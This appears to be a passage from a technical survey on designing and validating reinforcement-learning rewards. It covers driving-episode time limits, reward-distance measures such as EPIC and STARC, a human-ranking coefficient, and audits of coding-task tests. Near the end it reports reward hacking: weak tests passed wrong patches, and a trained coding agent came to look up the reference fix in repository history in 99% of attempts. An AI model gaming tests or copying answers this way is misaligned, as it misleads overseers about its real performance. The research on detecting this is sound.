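| 10 minutes | −600 | Driving, if the car covers more than about 0.14 km per crash |
| 40 minutes | −2,400 | Driving, even if the car is certain to crash halfway |

Two papers could therefore report the same reward even though their cars learned to do opposite things. The designer has to state both the time limit and how the algorithm treats a run that reaches it. LeTS-Drive's training discarded such runs, so the −120 is what a parked car would lose if the limit counted as a true ending. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration* states that the time limit is not a true ending and that the algorithm bootstraps there.

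The length of a step matters because γ applies once per step. Several of the ten papers used a γ of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps. That is 3.3 seconds in the racing game, where a step lasts a thirtieth of a second, but 40 seconds in a paper with 0.4-second steps and 200 seconds in one with 2-second steps. A reader who knows only γ can't tell whether a crash ten seconds ahead affects the car's choice.

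Changing the rule for when an episode ends may also require changing the reward. Jaeger and colleagues moved their agent to nuPlan, a simulator in which every run lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. After finishing, the agent could earn no more reward, so it had no incentive to avoid a crash. They therefore added a small bonus for every further moment without a serious violation.

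Some newer papers are more complete. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) gives its reward formula and lists the conditions that end an episode, including reaching 2,000 steps and driving too slowly for 10 seconds.

### What a passing reward can still get wrong

A reward of 100 points for arriving and −1,000,000 for a crash would easily pass the crash-or-park and indifference tests. However, it would not penalise the car for running red lights unless it hit something. The check for missing terms should catch this, but only if the designer thinks of red lights.

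Comparing a few drives can also miss situations that nobody expects to be difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) used an automated search to find road scenes that would expose a faulty reward. One was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the self-driving car crashed. The search was more effective than choosing the scenes that looked hardest.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that it's impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a task as complex as driving. They found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of the work by checking a formal model of the reward and the car against stated rules, such as that the car must lose comfort points whenever it accelerates too hard. The method returns counterexamples before training begins, but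 someone still has to write the rules. Other researchers measure how well a reward agrees with people's rankings of behaviour, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) warns that this measure is unreliable if the rankings don't reflect what people believe.

Knox and colleagues found a subtler problem when they tried to design a reward themselves. They measured progress as the share of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi service that always drops its passengers off halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, but they would prefer the second service for their own commutes. CaRL's reward has the same problem, as both services would average 50 points.

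## Comparing reward functions with each other, with human rankings and with wrong answers

The crash-or-park test compares two drives at a time. Researchers have also built measures of how much two reward functions differ, and of how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of many trajectories. When automatic tests determine the reward, as in programming, researchers can run those tests on wrong answers and count how many pass.

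The usual alternative is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this can make a good reward look bad, if training fails, and can also make a bad reward look good. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wanted, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

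### Removing shaping, then correlating

Two reward functions can have very different numbers and still favour the same policies, because one is a multiple of the other or contains potential-based shaping. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both kinds of difference. It first converts each reward R into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

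Here m(s) is the average reward for a step from state s, with the action and next state drawn at random, and $\bar{m}$ is the average reward over all steps.

The loop of three places from the racing-boat section shows how this removes shaping. A, B and C had potentials of 2, 5 and 3, and at γ = 0.9 the step from A to B earned 2.5 points of shaping. If every place is equally likely as a next state, steps out of B earn −2 on average, steps out of A earn 1, and all steps together average −0.33. For the step from A to B, the standard form is 2.5 + 0.9 × (−2) − 1 − 0.9 × (−0.33) = 0, and it is also 0 for every other step.

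EPIC then takes a sample of steps, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, and turns it into a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards A and B, and reward A is the right one, then

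$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\lVert R_A\rVert$ measures the typical size of A's rewards, and K is larger when the sample rarely includes steps that the two policies take. The bound also holds in untested environments, as long as the sample includes the steps that would occur there. But it is loose. For example, the bound is 1,600 × D if γ is 0.99, all rewards are 1 or −1, and K is 1, its smallest possible value. No two policies can differ by more than 200 points in that case, so the bound is useful only when D is below 0.125.

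In experiments, the distance was more informative than the bound. Gleave and colleagues used a maze where a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They compared the true reward with four learned rewards and with Mirage, a reward they built to defeat such measures. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. They computed each distance from three samples of steps, then trained agents on each reward and scored the agents with the true reward.

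| Reward | Distance, random steps | Distance, expert's steps | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| AIRL, using states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL, using states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
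| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The two rewards with small distances in every column also trained good agents when the researchers moved the wall. An agent trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the others, even though Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards on random steps or an expert's steps. It appears close because neither sample often reaches the remote spot. The mixture, in which control switched between the expert and random actions, exposed the problem, but a loophole in a place that no sample reaches would remain hidden.

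EPIC is also fast. On a simpler task, a rough version made 25 comparisons between five rewards in 17 seconds, while training agents on those rewards would have taken over four hours.

### Using the environment's dynamics

EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works, so it can report differences between rewards that don't matter in that environment. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. One reward gives 10 points for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 5 points either way. Both average 5, so they rank all policies identically. If the chance of success falls to 10%, the averages become 1 and 5, and the two rewards may favour different policies.

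DARD (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) is a measure that uses the environment's dynamics to pick realistic next states when it removes shaping. It came without a regret bound. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) found in *STARC* that steps the agent can't take can still affect DARD. In their example, two rewards are both 0 on every step the agent can take and differ only on the others, yet DARD gives a nonzero distance between them.

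STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that treat rewards as equivalent if they have the same average for each action. The simplest version fixes a policy π, such as acting at random, and computes

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^{\pi}(S') - V^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

where the next state S′ comes from the environment itself and $V^{\pi}$ is the return that π can expect from a state. The result is the advantage of action a over what π would do on average. STARC scales these advantages to a standard size and measures the distance between the two sets.

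The STARC distance is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also bound the loss under the first reward when someone replaces one policy with another that does at least as well under the second. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the first reward, this loss is at most a constant times the distance. For some pair of policies, it is also at least a smaller constant times the distance. A large STARC distance is therefore a warning that such a replacement could do worse under the first reward, whereas an EPIC distance can be positive even when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. The theorem only guarantees that the constants exist, so a designer can't calculate the size of the loss from the distance.

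To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and calculated the regret for each pair. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. Changing how STARC measures size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873.

The results were harder to use on a simulated robot arm, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distances from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, a shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90 when it should have scored 0. A reward with a second target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, but a designer who had only the 0.90 would probably conclude that the shaped copy was a different reward. Skalse and colleagues think it scored so high because noise in the estimate always adds to the distance.

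EPIC seems the better choice when the agent may end up in an environment unlike the one it trained in, and STARC when the designer can sample from the environment that matters. Both need a reference reward. Researchers who test methods for learning rewards usually have one, but a designer starting on a new task usually doesn't. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other instead, arguing that a large group of similar ones is more likely to be correct. That wouldn't help if all the methods had learned from the same flawed data.

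### When episodes can end

EPIC and STARC can also miss a change as simple as the wolf's time penalty. Adding a constant c to every step's reward is the same as shaping with the constant potential c/(γ−1). For a penalty of 0.1 a second and a γ of 0.99, the potential is 10 in every state. Both measures remove the effect of shaping, so they give a distance of 0 between the rewards with and without the penalty.

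This is correct if episodes never end, which the theory behind both measures assumes. Gleave and colleagues assume a discounted task with an infinite horizon, and Skalse and colleagues define the return as an infinite sum. When an episode ends at step T, shaping leaves behind the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. This term is 9.9 points if the wolf crashes after one second and about 8.2 after a 20-second chase, so the constant favours the crash by 1.7 discounted points. A plain time penalty has no correction on the last step to cancel this difference.

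The distance between a penalty of 0.1 per second and one of 1.3 would therefore also be 0, even though, by the earlier calculation, a wolf that always catches its sheep in 10 seconds should hunt under the first and crash under the second.

The remedy is to add an absorbing state after every termination, as in the section on the wolf, give it a reward of 0 under both functions, and include steps into it in the sample. The constant then applies only while the episode lasts, so it no longer counts as shaping. The EarlyTerm tasks from the same section, where every step earns 1 point in one task and −1 in the other, show how much the absorbing state can change the measured distance. Without it, both rewards are constant, so STARC gives a distance of 0 and EPIC is undefined, because correlation with a constant is undefined. With it, each reward is the negative of the other, and both measures give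 their largest possible distance.

Another option is to compare the returns of whole episodes, which Gleave and colleagues tried as a baseline for EPIC. For the wolf's three outcomes (a catch, a failed chase and a crash), the returns under the two penalties have a correlation of about 0.54, which gives a distance of 0.48. But if episodes start in different states, shaping changes their returns by different amounts, and in one test the baseline gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

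### Agreement with a person's ranking

A designer without a reference reward can ask someone who knows the task to rank some trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the ranking by return matches the person's:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a reversed ranking.

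The paper's example has four driving outcomes, one of them a gamble:

| Outcome | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful drive | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% chance of success, 10% chance of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Five of the six pairs agree, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The formula gives every pair equal weight, even though the one disagreement is the dangerous one. A reward whose only mistake was to rank parking above a successful drive would also score 0.67, although a car trained on it would stay parked.

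A reward function can match every human ranking and still be a bad one. Raising the crash penalty from 50 points to 91 puts all six pairs in the same order as the human rankings, but driving still scores better than parking for a car that crashes on 9% of its drives. The comparison misses this because nobody ranked parking against driving with that risk of a crash.

Unlike EPIC, the coefficient compares complete returns, so it can detect a constant offset if the ranked episodes differ in length. Suppose a designer prefers a catch to a failed chase, and a failed chase to a crash. With the times assumed for the wolf earlier, the returns are:

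| Penalty per second | Catch | Failed chase | Crash | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9 | −2 | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| 1.3 | −3 | −26 | −2.3 | −0.33 |

At 0.1, the best policy is still to hunt, but the low coefficient points to the pair of outcomes that led an unskilled wolf to crash. The paper defines returns for both finite and endless episodes, but it proves that shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only for endless episodes that start in the same way.

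### Choosing and tuning rewards with the coefficient

The 2025 paper also reports a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using the grid with food and water from the previous section, where many experienced people had designed faulty rewards. Each participant repeatedly chose between two reward functions, with a ranking of 12 trajectories to consult. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time with this information alone, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. The paper reports a 41% improvement, which is relative; the absolute gain was about 28 to 30 percentage points.

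Participants also found the work less demanding with the coefficient. They took about half as long on average, but the difference was not statistically significant and does not include the time needed to make the ranking.

This study took its ranking from the task's own evaluation measure instead of an expert, and used the same measure to judge which reward was better. It therefore shows that the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but it did not test whether real experts produce rankings that are good enough.

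Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) partly answered this question in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, and chose the better clip in each pair. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of the reward function to match these choices. All eleven could check the returns of both clips in a pair, and six also got the coefficient.

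Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. This difference is statistically significant but rests on very few people. The group without the coefficient had five participants, and its mean and standard error match one perfect result and four complete failures. If those were the results, one more success would have roughly halved the gap. The coefficient saved little labour, since participants changed the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

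Muslimani and colleagues therefore also trained reward functions to maximise the coefficient automatically. The coefficient itself changes in jumps, which rules out gradient descent, so they replaced it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC. For two trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, and a label y of 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, the score is

$$y\,\tanh\left(\alpha\,(G_1-G_2)\right)$$

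where α sets how sharply the score responds to the difference. The standard method, cross-entropy, keeps pushing hard on a pair that the reward gets badly wrong, while Soft-TAC almost gives up on it. If α is 1 and the reward favours the wrong trajectory by 3 points, the push is about 0.95 with cross-entropy and 0.01 with Soft-TAC.

In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Soft-TAC produced faster agents than cross-entropy. Muslimani and colleagues labelled the faster of two laps as better and used each method to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5, below the default of 1, because a few misjudged pairs cancelled out the rest. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7, and its agents averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for cross-entropy and 276.0 for the default reward. Soft-TAC also had the higher average on Lunar Lander, Hopper and a robot-arm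 task, but none of these differences was statistically significant. On Hopper, neither method reached half the return of agents trained on the true reward.

Soft-TAC nearly ignores pairs that the reward function badly misjudges, which is sensible if the labels are wrong. But a correct label can also be impossible to fit because the reward function lacks a term. For example, if a person rejects a drive for running a red light and the reward has no term for red lights, Soft-TAC would nearly ignore the pairs that could have revealed the omission.

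### Giving the reward wrong answers

In programming tasks, the reward usually comes from tests, and a designer can check those tests by running them on patches that don't fix the bug. Liu and colleagues did this for the coding tasks in Arctic-SWE. Each task has a written issue, a set of tests and a reference fix. The standard check runs the tests on only two answers, the original code, which must fail, and the reference fix, which must pass.

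Liu and colleagues gave 17,861 tasks that had passed this check to an agent running on the language model Qwen3.8-27B. The agent wrote wrong patches that a programmer might plausibly produce from the issue alone, and ran them through the scoring program used in training. On 5,351 tasks, or 30%, a wrong patch earned the full reward.

One issue reported that a function for inverting images failed on black-and-white ones. The reward depended on a single test, which called the function but ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed. Another issue asked for a class to be renamed. A patch that kept the old name and added the new one as an alias passed all 20 tests.

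The agent also tried correct patches that differed from the reference. The audit rejected another 3,143 tasks (17.6%) because their tests required details that were not in the issue. In one task, a command's help text lacked an option. A patch that added the option scored 0 because the test required the function to return the text instead of printing it.

The 30% could be too low, because the agent may have missed wrong patches that pass, or too high, because the agent is itself a language model and may sometimes have called a correct patch wrong. The best evidence that the label is meaningful comes from the results Liu and colleagues got when they repaired the tests.

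They had the same model strengthen the weak tests, and it succeeded on 4,909 of the 5,351 tasks. They then trained one model with the original tests and another with the stronger ones, on the same 4,889 tasks. By update 250, the model trained with the original tests had passed all eight attempts in a group on 40.9% of the tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with the stronger tests. But the model trained with the stronger tests did better on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks neither model had trained on. It reached 59.1% by update 200, while the other had not exceeded 55.5% by update 350.

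Some of the extra mastery under the original tests was therefore probably false. The 12-point gap doesn't measure how much, because the two models also learned different things. Most of the project's comparisons rest on a single training run each.

In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues trained one model on 7,500 tasks that had passed the audit, some with clearer issue text, and another on 7,500 tasks that had mostly failed it. The first model mastered 35.3% of its tasks, against 23.8% for the second, and the model with better rewards again did better on SWE-bench Verified. Better rewards thus went with lower training scores in one experiment and higher ones in the other, so a designer can't judge a reward by how quickly the training score rises.

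An audit with wrong patches can't catch an agent that copies the correct fix, because a copied fix passes any test, however strong. The software for these tasks originally included each project's later history, which contained the fix. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the share of attempts in which the agent looked at this history rose from about 5% at update 10 to 99% by update 200. Liu and colleagues responded by deleting the later history and blocking network access. The audit also checks only finished patches, so it would not reveal that stopping early scores better than attempting the task.

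### Help with writing the reward

Other proposals aim to improve the reward while the designer is writing it. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start by asking why each objective matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then picks measurable outcomes for these objectives and uses a diagram of causes and effects to drop redundant ones. Finally, a person answers questions about invented trips, such as whether saving ten minutes is worth $5. An algorithm chooses each question so that either answer cuts the range of possible weights roughly in half.

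This needs few questions, but it also means that no answer can contradict an earlier one. A single mistaken answer can therefore rule out the right weights permanently, and later answers would not reveal the mistake. The outcomes also need to be chosen carefully. Shi and Knox's example measures collisions by peak acceleration, which would also penalise a car for braking hard to avoid a collision.

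Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations the designer had in mind. If a robot's designer considered only grass and dirt, the reward isn't evidence of what the designer wants around lava. A robot that takes this uncertainty into account can avoid lava even if the written reward has no penalty for it. The method would miss a mistake in how the reward scores grass or dirt, because it assumes that the reward works well in the situations the designer considered.

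Reward reports, which Gilbert and colleagues proposed in 2022, record what a system is meant to optimise, how its designers chose the reward, and what they changed after observing its behaviour. They don't test anything, but designers can use them to state the discount factor, the time limit and how they handle unfinished episodes. Most of the driving papers in the previous section left these details out.
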